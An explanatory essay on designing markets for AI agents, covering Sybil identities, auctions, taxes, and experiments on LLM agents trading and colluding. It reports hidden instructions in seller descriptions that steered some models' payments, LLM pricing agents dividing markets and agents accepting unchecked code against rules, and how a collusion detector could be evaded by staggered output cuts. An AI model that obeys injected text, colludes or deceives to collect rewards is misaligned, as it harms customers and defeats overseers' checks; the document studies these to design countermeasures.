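Traupman's *Resisting Sybils in Peer-to-peer Markets* describes full personalisation, in which each user sees its own set of scores for other agents, as a necessary condition for a Sybil-proof system. The drawback is that no agent has a single public score, and a newcomer has no standing until someone vouches for it.

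### False names in an auction

False identities can do harm even in systems without reputations. The owner who split one job into nine processes to get nine tenths of a computer was using false identities. Bidders can also use them to manipulate auctions, including one that is incentive-compatible when every bidder has a single identity.

The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) auction sells several items at once. Each bidder states what it would pay for each combination of items, and the auctioneer chooses the allocation with the highest total stated value. Each winner then pays the loss that its presence causes the other bidders. This loss is the total value the others would have received if the winner had stayed away, minus the value they receive now.

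Two computing slots are for sale. X and Y each need both, and the pair is worth 10 to X and 8 to Y. If both bid honestly, X wins and pays 8, the value Y loses because X takes part. Y can't do better by exaggerating under its own name, because if it claimed 11, it would win but pay 10 for slots worth 8 to it.

Now Y enters as two bidders, Y1 and Y2, and each offers 9 for one slot. Their combined 18 beats X's 10, so each wins a slot. If Y1 had stayed away, the best allocation would have given both slots to X, for a value of 10. With Y1 present, the other bidders get a total value of 9, all of it Y2's. Y1 therefore pays 10 − 9 = 1, and Y2 pays 1 for the same reason. Y has bought both slots for 2 and gains 6, and would have paid nothing if each name had offered 10. The seller's income falls from 8 to 2, and the slots go to the agent that values them less.

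*The Effect of False-name Bids in Combinatorial Auctions* (Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara, 2002) proved that no combinatorial auction, whatever its payment rule, can always give the items to those who value them most and also make it best for every bidder to bid honestly under a single name.

The argument uses the same numbers. If Y1 and Y2 were real, separate bidders, each willing to pay 9, an efficient auction would have to let them win against X. Either could have offered just over 1 and still won, so an auction that rewards honesty can't charge either of them much more than 1. A single bidder that values each slot at 9 could pose as both of them, so the auction can't charge that bidder much more than 2 for the pair, or it would bid under two names. But then Y, which values the pair at only 8, can claim to be that bidder and win both slots for about 2, so removing the incentive to use false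 names gives Y an incentive to lie about its value.

The designer can avoid this problem by giving up some efficiency, verifying who the bidders are, or selling goods for which the problem does not arise. Yokoo and colleagues show that VCG is safe when a new bidder adds less value the more bidders are already there. This condition holds for identical items if each additional unit is worth no more to a bidder than the last. The condition fails here because one slot is useless to X without the other. When X is the only other bidder, Y1's offer of 9 adds nothing to the total value, but when Y2 is also bidding, it adds 8. An agent that needs processor time, memory and a dataset together to do a job creates the same problem.

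### A registry in use

The largest open test of agent reputation so far is ERC-8004, a proposed standard for registries on blockchains, which are public ledgers that many computers maintain jointly. It went live on the Ethereum blockchain on 29 January 2026 and on BNB Smart Chain and Base a few days later. Anyone can register an agent. An identity registry gives the agent a number and points to a file that describes its services, and a reputation registry stores reviews. The standard also describes a validation registry for independent checks of an agent's work. Payments run through separate systems such as x402, which lets an agent pay for a web service as part of requesting it.

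The design ties a score only loosely to an agent. Each identity is a token that its owner can sell, and reviews are attached to the agent's number, so they stay with that number after a sale. Owners can also point an identity to a new description file at any time.

*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) collected every registration and review on the three blockchains up to 13 May 2026. The validation registry was not yet operating on any of them.

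| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Reviews | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviews without evidence of a payment or task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers suspected of being false identities | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no reviews left without those reviewers | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
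| Median cost of posting a review | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Most agents registered under ERC-8004 are placeholders. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* reports that Mafrur and Khusumanegara, who also studied the standard's early use, found many registrations but little activity. The reviews are also unreliable. To stop owners from reviewing their own agents, the contract blocks reviews only from the owner's registered address, so an owner can fund a new wallet and post a review from there.

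The reviews measure different things, because the standard lets reviewers enter any number under any label. On Base, for example, 730 entries give an agent's revenue. The built-in summary is a simple average of whatever reviews the user selects, so one extreme entry can change it greatly. The agent with the most reviews had 1,552, averaging 99.9, and Xiong and colleagues calculate that a single entry of about −155,000 would bring that average down to 0.

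Limiting entries to between 0 and 100 would stop that trick, but scores would still be cheap to fake. An agent with four reviews averaging 80 needs four more of 100 to reach 90, which would cost about a cent on Base. The median agent in the data needed only one such review. On Base, the median agent had received $0.70 in traceable payments, 259 times the cost of a review. In the worked example, by contrast, a new identity cost more than a quarter of what a good reputation was worth.

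The figures for suspected false identities are less certain than the rest. Xiong and colleagues flagged reviewers whose wallets got their first money from the same source, directly or through other reviewers, but a service that sets up wallets for many unrelated customers could leave the same trace. The largest groups also moved through long lists of agents and reused the same scores and labels, which supports the suspicion. Among agents that also had other reviews, the flagged reviews raised the median score by 11 points on Ethereum and lowered it by 9 on BNB Smart Chain. Much of the activity may be automated filler, and Xiong and colleagues did not try to establish whether anyone lost money by relying on it.

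The standard warns that unfiltered averages are open to Sybil attacks, and it relies on other services to choose credible reviewers and compute better scores. Xiong and colleagues found that the systems it needs for rating reviewers did not yet exist. *AgentValve* adds that an agent that bases payment decisions directly on such a score has no limit on its potential losses.

Xiong and colleagues recommend that the registry use medians, cap the influence of each reviewer and each source of funds, and require every review to refer to a real payment or task. The payment rule would help less than it seems to, because an owner can hire its own agent from a second wallet and get the money back, so a false review costs only the transaction fees. The cap on each source of funds is more promising, although an owner who knows about it will try harder to hide where the money came from.

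Even accurate records may not be enough. In CoopEval, where nobody could fake a history, reputation still raised cooperation less than any other mechanism.

### Privacy and open entry

In *The Sybil Attack*, Douceur (2002) argued that without a central authority to certify identities, one party can always pose as many, except under unrealistic assumptions. Making every owner prove who it is would address this, but a public record tied to a legal name exposes everything the owner's agents buy and shuts out people who can't or won't identify themselves. Friedman and Resnick give the example of online support groups for people with AIDS, which could not function without some guarantee of anonymity.

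Entry fees avoid the need for names, but a fee high enough to deter rich owners from cheating can keep poor owners out. In one of Friedman and Resnick's examples, players stay for ten rounds on average, and money matters a hundredth as much to wealthy players as to poor ones. Cheating a cooperator once brings an extra payoff of 1, so a fee has to exceed 100 to deter the wealthy. A poor player stays out at that price because they expect to gain only 10 from taking part.

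Their own solution separates the question of who someone is from the question of how many names they have. An intermediary issues each person one pseudonym for each market, and never a second. Cryptography can keep the intermediary from learning which pseudonym belongs to whom, and Friedman and Resnick explain the method with an envelope and carbon paper:

1. The applicant writes a pseudonym on a sheet, seals it in an envelope with carbon paper, and signs the outside with their real name.
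2. The intermediary checks that this person has not applied before and signs the envelope without opening it. The carbon paper copies its signature onto the sheet.
3. The applicant takes out the sheet, which now carries the intermediary's signature next to a pseudonym that the intermediary has never seen.

Other players can refuse to trust anyone without such a certificate, so a cheater can't shed its record and honest newcomers need no probation. The intermediary could still guess which pseudonym belongs to an applicant by watching which one appears just after the application, so applicants should wait before using theirs. *Let's verify real people, not real names* (2015), a blog post about Facebook's real-name rule, takes a similar position.

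The infrastructure that Tomašev and colleagues propose for agent economies includes verifiable credentials, which are signed statements that others can check. A one-per-person certificate would have to belong to an agent's owner, since one person may have good reason to run a thousand agents. All of those agents would share one record, and Y could no longer bid in the auction under two names. But Y could still offer another certificate holder up to 6 to bid on its behalf, because the second name raised Y's gain from 0 to 6.

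## Auctions, prices and taxes in agent markets

Robots A and B lost their errand because each could move the price by misstating its own figure. A second-price auction removes that incentive for buyers. Each bidder submits a sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. This is the VCG auction for a single item.

Suppose three agents bid for an hour on a fast processor, and the hour is worth 9, 7 and 4 to their respective owners. If all three bid honestly, the first agent wins, pays the second-highest bid of 7 and gains 2. It can't lower the price by changing its own bid, because any bid above 7 would win at the same price and any bid below 7 would lose. The other two could win only by bidding more than 9, and would then pay 9 for an hour worth 7 or 4 to their owners.

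The same holds for any set of values. The highest rival bid acts as a fixed price, and an honest bid wins whenever that price is below the agent's value. An agent doesn't have to guess what the others will do, so a weak model can bid as well as a strong one. The auctioneer only needs to know the bids. But bidders need a way to check that the second-highest bid was real, since a seller could raise the price to 8.90 by bidding under a false name.

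Language models may be honest for reasons other than incentives. Researchers can study this in matching markets, where agents rank the places they want, such as jobs or schools, and a central rule assigns them. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, 2026) found that such rules generally gave more stable and efficient results than free negotiation. Under two of the rules, the agents ranked their options truthfully much more often than people had in comparable experiments. But honesty is not always the best strategy under one of those two rules, and a third rule that always makes it the best strategy did not always produce more honesty. Some of the honesty probably came from the models themselves, so a designer can't assume that a model trained to win would show it too.

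### Equal budgets and the envy test

The auction gives the hour to the agent that bids 9, but its owner may not need the hour most, because willingness to pay depends on wealth as well as need. The agent that bids 9 might work for a trading firm that will hardly notice the expense, and the agent that bids 4 might work for a patient who wants to compare treatments and has only 5 left.

In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev and colleagues draw on the philosopher Ronald Dworkin to propose giving every user the same amount of a virtual currency. Users' agents bid with it for shared resources such as processor time, datasets and priority slots. A bid then shows how much a user wants one resource compared with the other things the same budget could buy.

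The aim is to pass Dworkin's envy test, under which no user should prefer another user's purchases and leftover currency to their own. This requires equal budgets. If everyone starts with 100 tokens and faces the same prices, each user could have afforded whatever any other user bought, and would have bought it if they preferred it. If one user starts with 500, the others may envy purchases they could not afford.

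Even with equal budgets, bids don't measure need. A patient who spends 80 of 100 tokens comparing treatments has 20 left for everything else, while a healthy user has all 100 for other things. The result still passes the envy test, because the patient could have bought what the healthy user bought.

Equal budgets also don't make agents equally capable. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that a better agent may bid more effectively or get more out of the same resources. The second-price rule protects weaker bidders less when a budget has to last across several auctions. An agent with 10 tokens that honestly bids 9 today and pays 7 has only 3 left for a more important job tomorrow. Deciding when to bid less takes forecasting, which a stronger model is likely to do better.

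The designer must also be able to count people. Equal budgets give users a reason to pose as several people, and users without an agent are not represented in the bidding.

### Paying an agent to give way

*Virtual Agent Economies* suggests that when two assistants want the same holiday room, one can pay the other to yield. Suppose A has the first claim on the room. Its user values the room 25 tokens more than the next-best one, while B's user values it 60 tokens more. If B pays A 40 tokens to step aside, B's user is 20 tokens better off than in the other room, and A's user is 15 better off than if A had kept the room. A can spend the 40 tokens on a request that matters more to its user.

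Any payment between 25 and 60 would work, so the two assistants face the same haggling problem as the robots. Compensation also attracts agents that don't want the room. An assistant whose user is staying at home could claim it just to be paid for giving it up. Losing bidders in a second-price auction receive nothing, so these agents would have no such reason to enter. A platform that pays agents to yield therefore needs evidence that they would have used what they gave up, such as a booking they would have had to pay for.

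### Mission economies

Tomašev and colleagues also want to direct agent markets towards public goals. They call this approach "mission economies", drawing on Mariana Mazzucato's work on missions in economic policy. A public body might choose a goal, such as reducing plastic pollution, and the market would reward agents that contribute to it. They suggest that AI agents may be easier to coordinate than people because designers can build the goal into the currency and make payment depend on automatic checks.

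The body in charge must be able to measure progress towards the goal. If it pays 5 tokens for each tonne of plastic removed from a river, it must also be able to tell whether someone dumped the plastic there first. Tomašev and colleagues warn that advanced agents may use deception to collect rewards without doing the intended work.

They also report that mission-oriented policies have yet to succeed in many areas where people have proposed them. They cite five criticisms by Kirchherr and colleagues, including that such policies favour top-down government, pick winners and have unintended consequences. Progress on an environmental mission, for example, could hold back growth in poorer countries. A mission economy would make agents pursue a chosen goal more efficiently, which is harmful if the goal is bad.

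### Taxes on harm to others

Auction prices reflect what the bidders want but leave out costs to everyone else, which economists call externalities. A Pigouvian tax charges whoever causes an externality an amount equal to the harm.

In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev and colleagues propose charging agents a fee to add entries to a database that many agents search. An agent that fills the database with near-duplicates makes searches less accurate and more expensive for everyone else. The database would therefore compare each new entry with verified existing ones to set the fee, which would be high for an entry that is 95% redundant and low for new, verifiable information.

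Suppose 1,000 other agents use the database, and a completely redundant entry does 0.01 of harm to each of them, or 10 in total. The harm is proportional to the redundancy, and the agent that adds an entry pays a fee equal to the harm. Each entry is worth 3 to that agent. Without a fee, the agent adds everything. With the fee, it drops a 95% redundant entry, for which it would pay 9.5, but still adds a 10% redundant entry, for which it pays 1. The cut-off is 30% redundancy, where the harm to others equals the benefit to the agent. The designer needs to know how much harm an entry causes, but not how much it is worth to the agent that adds it.

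Similarity is only a rough measure of that harm. If the agent rewords its duplicate to score 20%, the fee falls to 2, and the agent gains 1 while the others still lose 9.5. An independent confirmation of an important result may also look redundant. Tomašev and colleagues accept that redundancy is sometimes useful and that different problems would need different ways of estimating the value of information.

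They also suggest small taxes on interactions between agents, modelled on the Tobin tax on financial transactions. When messages cost almost nothing, agents are tempted to send floods of offers, query a service constantly or probe others for weaknesses, and a tax would discourage this. With a tax of 0.001 per message, a negotiation of 20 messages costs 0.02, while 100,000 speculative offers cost 100. The platform only has to count messages to apply the tax, but the tax is the same for a useful question as for spam. Agents could also avoid most of it by packing many offers into one message.

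### Certificates for careful agents

Safety checks take time and computing power, so careful agents may cost more than careless ones. If buyers can't tell them apart, careless agents can drive careful ones out of the market, which economists call adverse selection. Suppose a careful job costs 8 to do and is worth 10 to the buyer, while a careless job costs 4 and is worth 5. If half the agents are careful, a job is worth 7.5 on average, and buyers won't pay more than that. The careful agents can't cover their costs, so they leave, and buyers then pay at most 5. The market has lost the more valuable service, since careful work created a gain of 2 per job, compared with 1 for careless work.

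Tomašev and colleagues propose safety certificates that allow careful agents to charge more. If a certificate costs 0.5 per job, a careful agent that has one can charge up to 10 and keep 1.5. But a careless agent that passed would earn 5.5 per job instead of 1. If agents have to pay the 0.5 whether or not they pass, a careless agent gains by applying whenever its chance of passing is above 10%. To deter careless agents, the assessor has to catch at least nine out of ten of them.

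To certify an agent, an assessor must predict how it will behave on jobs it hasn't done yet. Tomašev and colleagues concede that the costs and risks of complex tasks can't always be estimated in advance. Certificates also don't help much when an agent harms people other than its buyer, because buyers have little reason to pay extra for other people's safety. That case calls for a tax or a minimum standard for entry.

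### The same agents under different rules

Earlier research used simulated populations to search for good economic policies. Zheng and colleagues' AI Economist (2020) applied this approach to taxes, and Karten and colleagues' LLM Economist (2025) extended it to language models. More recently, researchers have tested how well ordinary markets work when language models do the trading.

Chupilkin (2026), in *Artificial Institutions*, kept the agents and their payoffs the same and changed only the market rule. Four buyers valued an item at 100, 90, 70 and 50, and four sellers had costs of 30, 45, 65 and 85. The best outcome is three trades with a total gain of 120. Each model played ten markets of five periods under each of five rules:

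- In a call market, everyone submits a sealed bid or asking price, and the platform matches the highest bids with the lowest asking prices.
- In a posted-offer market, sellers post prices, and each buyer accepts one or passes.
- In a posted-bid market, the roles are reversed.
- In a continuous double auction, traders arrive one at a time and either accept a standing offer, make a new one or pass.
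- In bilateral bargaining, the platform pairs buyers and sellers at random, and each side names one price.

The table gives the share of the possible gain that the traders achieved, in per cent.

| Rule | GPT-5 mini | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call market | 92.3 | 98.2 | 63.8 | 100.0 | 88.6 |
| Posted offers | 68.2 | 74.8 | 54.8 | 68.2 | 66.5 |
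| Posted bids | 68.0 | 85.8 | 51.1 | 59.8 | 66.2 |
| Continuous double auction | 80.4 | 89.1 | 81.4 | 35.2 | 71.5 |
| Bilateral bargaining | 54.4 | 57.1 | 33.2 | 81.0 | 56.4 |

The rule and the model both mattered, but their combination mattered most. In an analysis of variance on the twenty results in the table, the rule accounts for about 32% of the variation and the model for 22%. The remaining 46% comes from how particular models did under particular rules, together with chance. Gemini, for example, had a perfect score in the call market but the lowest score in the double auction.

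The call market prices trades at the midpoint, as the robots' platform did, so it doesn't make honesty the best strategy. It probably worked well because it brings together the traders with the most to gain. The buyer at 100 and the seller at 30 can both shade their figures heavily and still trade. Under random pairing, the buyer at 70 may meet the seller at 65, and even slight shading can prevent a deal.

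The rule also affected how buyers and sellers split the gains. Buyers received 83.7% when sellers posted the prices, but only 14.3% when buyers posted them. The side that posted prices often made its offers generous enough to be accepted and gave most of the gain to the other side. A platform could therefore favour one side by having the other post the prices.

### Different agents under the same rule

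In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026) kept the auction rule fixed and changed the model. They repeated a 1962 experiment by Vernon Smith in which people in a double auction soon found the competitive price without being told it. In the repeat, 11 buyers and 11 sellers traded for five rounds, and the best outcome was six trades per round at about $2.00. Each market used a single model and ran ten times.

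By the last round, GPT-5.4 mini achieved 91% of the possible gain, Gemini 3.1 Pro 72% and the full GPT-5.4 67%. GPT-5.4 mini's typical prices were still 11.7% away from $2.00, compared with 3.5% in Smith's experiment. GPT-5.4 averaged between 2.2 and 3.8 trades per round, because its agents kept improving their offers by one cent without closing a deal.

The difference here clearly came from the agents, but the more capable models did not produce the better market. Struski and colleagues caution that they did not design the experiment to measure the effect of model size. Each agent was supposed to maximise its own profit, and holding out for a better price is reasonable for one trader but costly when everyone does it. A different rule might also help, such as a fee of more than one cent per offer, which would make it unprofitable to improve an offer by one cent at a time.

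### Magentic Marketplace

Agents in the experiments above knew exactly what they were buying. In *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a simulated market from Microsoft, customers' agents first had to find a suitable seller. In the larger version, agents for 100 customers dealt with agents for 300 businesses that sold either restaurant meals or contractors' services. A customer's agent searched for businesses, asked them questions, received proposals and paid for one. To the customer, an order was worth twice its average price if it met every requirement, and nothing otherwise.

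The search rule had a large effect. When the platform gave each agent the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the best possible result. All the models did worse when they had to write their own queries and sort through the results. With 100 search results instead of three, customers' total gain fell by 4.3% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and 65.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses however many they found, and a tax on messages would give them even less reason to compare businesses.

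Every model also favoured the first proposal it received, accepting it 60% to 100% of the time. A business therefore gains more by replying quickly than by improving its service. This is a weakness in the agents, but a better market rule might limit it. The platform could hold all proposals until a deadline and deliver them together, as a call market does with bids. The stronger models would probably handle this well, since they chose almost evenly among identical businesses in a list. The small model Qwen3-4B might not, as it picked the third restaurant listed 57% of the time.

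Resistance to manipulation depended mainly on the model. Some businesses added fake awards, invented reviews or hidden instructions to their descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected, but hidden instructions often led GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B to send every payment to the dishonest business. These models are about a year old, and newer ones may do better, but an open market will also contain cheap models.

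### When one agent bargains better

Differences in ability matter most when agents haggle. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had buyer and seller agents negotiate over real consumer products. Tomašev and colleagues cite the study as evidence that more capable assistants get better deals for their users.

Anthropic found the same in *Project Deal*, where agents traded employees' real belongings. It ran four markets, three of them simulated and one whose deals the employees carried out. In two markets, everyone's agent was Claude Opus 4.5. In the other two, each employee had a 50% chance of being represented by Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more on average than Haiku, and paid $2.45 less when buying. The median price was $12. A broken bicycle went to the same buyer for $38 when Haiku represented the seller and $65 when Opus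 did. Instructions to bargain aggressively made no significant difference.

The employees hardly noticed the difference between the models. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who used each model once in the mixed markets, 11 preferred their results with Haiku. Users therefore can't be relied on to switch away from an agent that bargains badly.

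Agent quality determined who gained in *Project Deal*, but only because the agents haggled freely. In a second-price auction, a weaker agent such as Haiku would only have had to state what an item was worth to its user. No auction rule can supply that value, and even a strong agent can misjudge it. In the market whose trades were real, where every agent was Opus, one employee's agent bought him the same snowboard he already owned.

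Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) tested rules inside a single business, a small office shop run by a Claude agent. The shop lost money in the first phase. For the second, Anthropic gave it a newer model, better tools and a second agent as chief executive, whose approval was required for financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and both gave up all the revenue from a sale. The chief executive approved requests for leniency about eight times as often as it refused them. It ran on the same underlying model as the shopkeeper and shared many of its blind spots.

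The shopkeeper did better when it had to follow a fixed procedure of checking prices and delivery dates with its research tools before quoting them. It then quoted higher prices and longer delivery times, but both were more realistic. Anthropic considers this one of the most effective changes, although it also changed the model and tools, and the figures don't separate the effects of each change.

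A customer proposed fixing a price in advance for a large delivery of onions in January, and no procedure covered the request. Both agents were ready to sign until another employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts.

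## Detecting violations and punishing them

The shop's agents needed only a reminder that the onion contract was illegal. When agents profit from breaking a rule, a reminder usually isn't enough, and someone has to detect violations and impose a penalty larger than the gain. In the prisoner's dilemma, any fine above 1 was enough to make agents work carefully because the platform caught every skimped job. If it caught only one in four, the fine would have to be above 4.

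### How large the sanction must be

A self-interested agent has no reason to break a rule if

*pS* ≥ *G*,

where *G* is the gain from the violation, *p* is the chance of detection and *S* is the sanction.

Two hypothetical firms sell the same good. In each round, each firm's agent chooses how much to make, and the price is 100 − *Q*/2, where *Q* is their combined output. Each unit costs 40 to make. If each agent picks the most profitable output given what the other makes, both make 40 units, the price is 60 and each firm earns 800. If they collude and make only 30 each, the price rises to 70 and each firm earns 900. Collusion earns each firm an extra 100 a round, while customers pay 10 more per unit and buy 20 fewer.

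Each firm is also tempted to cheat the other. If its partner makes 30 units, a firm's most profitable output is 45, which earns it 1,012.50 for one round. The colluding firms therefore face their own prisoner's dilemma, which repeated dealings can solve. With a grim trigger, collusion holds if the chance of another round is above about 0.53.

Suppose colluding firms each gain 100 per round, and a detector reviews the market every five rounds with a 0.5 chance of recognising collusion. Each firm has gained 500 by the time of the review, so the sanction has to be 1,000 for the expected penalty to match the gain. A sanction of 200 would offset only one round's gain, because each firm would expect to pay 100. If the detector could catch the firms in any of the five rounds, with the same 0.5 chance overall, and collusion then stopped, they would gain less before detection and a sanction of about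 770 would be enough.

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) states a condition that compares the gain from one round with the chance of detection over a whole monitoring window. A sanction set by this condition is too low unless the window is one round long.

A sanction of 1,000 is more than a colluding firm earns in a round, so the firm may be unable to pay. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that agents deposit a bond before they take on high-consequence tasks, and lose it if an independent AI overseer finds malice or negligence.

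A detector can also flag firms that obey the rule. If this one wrongly flags competing firms in 10% of reviews, breaking the rule raises a firm's chance of being sanctioned only from 10% to 50%. To deter violations, the sanction must therefore satisfy (0.5 − 0.1)*S* ≥ 500. The minimum sanction rises to 1,250, and honest firms pay an average of 125 per review.

A fixed fine also requires the designer to guess how long violations will last. Damages avoid this because they grow with the harm. In the example, each colluding firm overcharges its customers by 10 on each of 30 units, or 300 a round. If it has a 0.5 chance of having to repay all of this, it expects to lose 150 for every round in which it gains 100, however long the collusion lasts. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) notes a similar contrast in the economist Joseph Harrington's model of a cartel, where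 fixed fines alone don't change the price the cartel settles on, but larger damages lower it.

### The governance graph

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, who argue for governing agents through institutions, built a system that detects and punishes collusion automatically. The system is built around a governance graph, a public file that lists the states a firm can be in and the permitted moves between them. The enforcement software can make only those moves.

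Each rule in the file specifies whom it applies to, what they must do, when the rule is triggered and what follows if they break it. One rule obliges every firm to choose its quantities independently. If the public market records contain evidence of collusion, the firm moves from "active" to "warning". Enforcement then works as follows:

1. A detector compares quantities and market shares with fixed thresholds, without using a language model. It looks for firms that change output in the same direction at once, firms whose outputs stay very similar for several rounds, products that one firm dominates, and firms that concentrate on one product.
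2. If the evidence crosses the thresholds, the detector opens a case, and a set of published instructions selects a move on the graph.
3. A controller checks that the graph allows this move from the firm's current state and that any waiting period is over. It then carries out the move and records it in a permanent log.
4. Before the next decision, every firm receives a notice with its own status, the other firms' status and advice on how to recover.

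A warning costs the firm nothing. Fines take 35% of a round's profit, then 75%, then 100%, with a minimum of $200. A suspended firm cannot produce anything for a fixed period, such as five rounds. In a market with two firms, suspension also leaves customers with a single seller, which is a good reason to use it rarely.

Warnings and suspensions expire, and two consecutive rounds of improvement earn a firm a credit that lowers its fine by one level. A firm gets no relief while its market's Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI) is above 0.65. The HHI measures concentration as the sum of the squared market shares, which is 0.5 for two equal firms and 1 for a monopoly. Without the possibility of relief, a firm already at the highest fine would have less reason to stop colluding.

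### Dividing a market

The test case comes from *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (Lin, Ojha and colleagues, 2024), which studied whether two firms would divide a market between them. The firms sell products A and B, and each product follows the price rule above. In the main version, one firm makes A for 40 and B for 50, and the other firm's costs are reversed. Competing firms would sell both products at 63.33 and earn about 1,444 each per round. If each firm made only the product it makes more cheaply and limited output to 60 units, both prices would be 70 and each firm would earn 1,800.

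Lin and colleagues told the agents to maximise long-run profit and ran the market for 50 rounds, without the agents knowing how many there would be. The agents could not communicate, but they saw up to 15 rounds of market history and kept notes for themselves. In one run with GPT-4.1, each firm became the only seller of one product. Consumer surplus, the difference between what customers were willing to pay and what they paid, fell to about 73% of its competitive level.

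Lin and colleagues report that agents never returned to a market they had left, although returning would have raised their short-term profit. They take this as a sign that the agents expected retaliation.

That reading doesn't fit every case, because firms can divide a market without restricting output. Many of the six models tested divided the products, but only a few also held back production at customers' expense. In a run with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one firm noted that its rival had abandoned A and was making 85 units of B. At that volume, B costs at most 57.50, less than under competition. Making B as well would have earned the first firm no more than 28 a round, so it had little reason to make B even if it expected no retaliation. The instructions also told agents that producing none of a product might be justified if this raised profit.

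Market shares alone therefore can't establish collusion. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) treats enforcement as the defining feature of collusion, so it tests whether agents enforce a cartel.

### Fines against a written prohibition

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared three regimes in this market. The first had no rules against collusion. In the second, each agent's instructions banned collusion, market division and output restriction and warned that decisions might be monitored, but nothing enforced the ban. The third used the governance graph.

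The experiments tested GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, each against a copy of itself and against each of the others. Each of these six pairings was run 15 times under every regime, for a total of 90 runs per regime. A collusion tier from 0 to 4, where 4 is severe collusion, summarises how far concentration and specialisation exceeded their competitive levels.

| | No rules | Written prohibition | Enforcement |
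|---|---|---|---|
| Mean collusion tier | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs at tier 3 or 4 | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Concentration above competitive level | 49% | 42% | 18% |
| Specialisation above competitive level, more specialised firm | 137% | 125% | 27% |
| Mean total profit of both firms | $79,829 | $76,711 | $66,815 |

Enforcement lowered the mean tier in all six configurations. The written prohibition lowered it from 3.20 to 2.40 for Grok-4 Fast but raised it from 2.93 to 3.60 for GPT-5 Mini. Across the 90 enforced runs, the system issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions. The controller refused another 244 requests for suspension because the firms had not shown signs of coordination for enough consecutive rounds.

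### How much the fines explain

The drop in collusion tiers is large and consistent, but it doesn't show that customers were better off. The tiers depend on concentration and specialisation, which the detector also monitors, so an agent that learns to avoid fines will score better whether or not prices fall.

Suppose both firms cut their output of both products by 18% from the competitive level. Their market shares and each firm's balance between A and B stay the same, so the run scores tier 0. But both prices rise to 70, as high as under perfect market division, and each firm earns about 1,582 instead of 1,444. The detector might flag the cut if both firms made it in the same round, but they could make it at different times.

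Nothing indicates that the agents did this. Profits fell under enforcement, although fines account for part of the fall. Prices or consumer surplus would show whether the agents did it, but Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues report neither.

The profits under the regime without rules are also hard to interpret, because the paper doesn't state how many rounds each run had. Two competing firms would together earn about $2,889 a round, so $79,829 equals their profits from 27.6 rounds. One of the paper's sample notices comes from round 25. If the runs had 25 rounds, the firms earned about a tenth more than competing firms would have. If the runs had 30 rounds, the firms earned 8% less, so dividing the market did not raise their profits.

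It is also unclear whether the agents responded to the fines or to the notices that came with them. In the sample notices, firms under review or paying fines were told to diversify and avoid market division. The fines may have been too small to deter a firm that weighed them against the gains from market division. Each firm received an average of 2.4 fines per run. One firm's penalties totaled $3,028 according to its round 25 notice, while perfect market division for 24 rounds would have earned it about $8,500 more than competing.

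*Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) used a different task to test a penalty with and without an explanation. Two agents checked each other's code, and the rules allowed them to accept a partner's work only after reading its complete log. The logs were too long to send, so the agents could comply only by rejecting everything, but accepting usually earned them 10 points. Once a pair had begun to accept each other's work anyway, Cahyono deducted 10 points for each acceptance. Some pairs saw only the lower reward, while others also received an audit message that named the violation. The table gives the share of episodes in which both agents still accepted.

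| | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Unexplained penalty | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| Penalty with audit message | 19% | 82% | 86% |

The explanation affected GPT-6-Luna far more than the penalty did, and neither had much effect on the other two models. This was a weak test of punishment, because the penalty only cancelled the reward for accepting correct work. Cahyono also did not test an audit message without a penalty. Still, the results make it plausible that the notices caused part of the effect in the market experiment too.

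Changing the task worked much better than punishing the agents. Cahyono let agents that had been colluding send complete logs, and planted faulty work to see whether they would accept it. Two of the models accepted it in none of 45 cases, and Gemini accepted it in 2 of 45. A designer should therefore check that agents can comply before raising a penalty.

The market experiment also gave enforcement an advantage by comparing tuned enforcement rules with a single, untuned written prohibition. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tried several sets of enforcement rules, discarded those that failed to reduce severe market division and retested the best on a second family of models. They then varied the fines and credits of the version they had chosen. They fixed the rules before collecting the results in the table, which rules out picking the best results afterwards. But they describe no similar search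 for the best wording of the prohibition, and its opposite effects on Grok-4 Fast and GPT-5 Mini suggest that wording could matter.

At least one firm received a warning or a sanction in 81 of the 90 runs, and the first took effect around the fifth round on average in those runs. The system therefore seems to have corrected collusion after it began more than it prevented it. The sample notices show the fine rate only to firms already paying fines, so a firm that had never paid one could not compare the rate with the gain from colluding. Correcting collusion after it begins may be good enough in a market with dozens of rounds, but it would not help with a violation that does all its damage at once.

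Some of those 81 runs may have included false alarms. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues set the thresholds to keep false alarms low, accepting that the detector would miss some early collusion, but they don't report how often it flags firms that aren't colluding.

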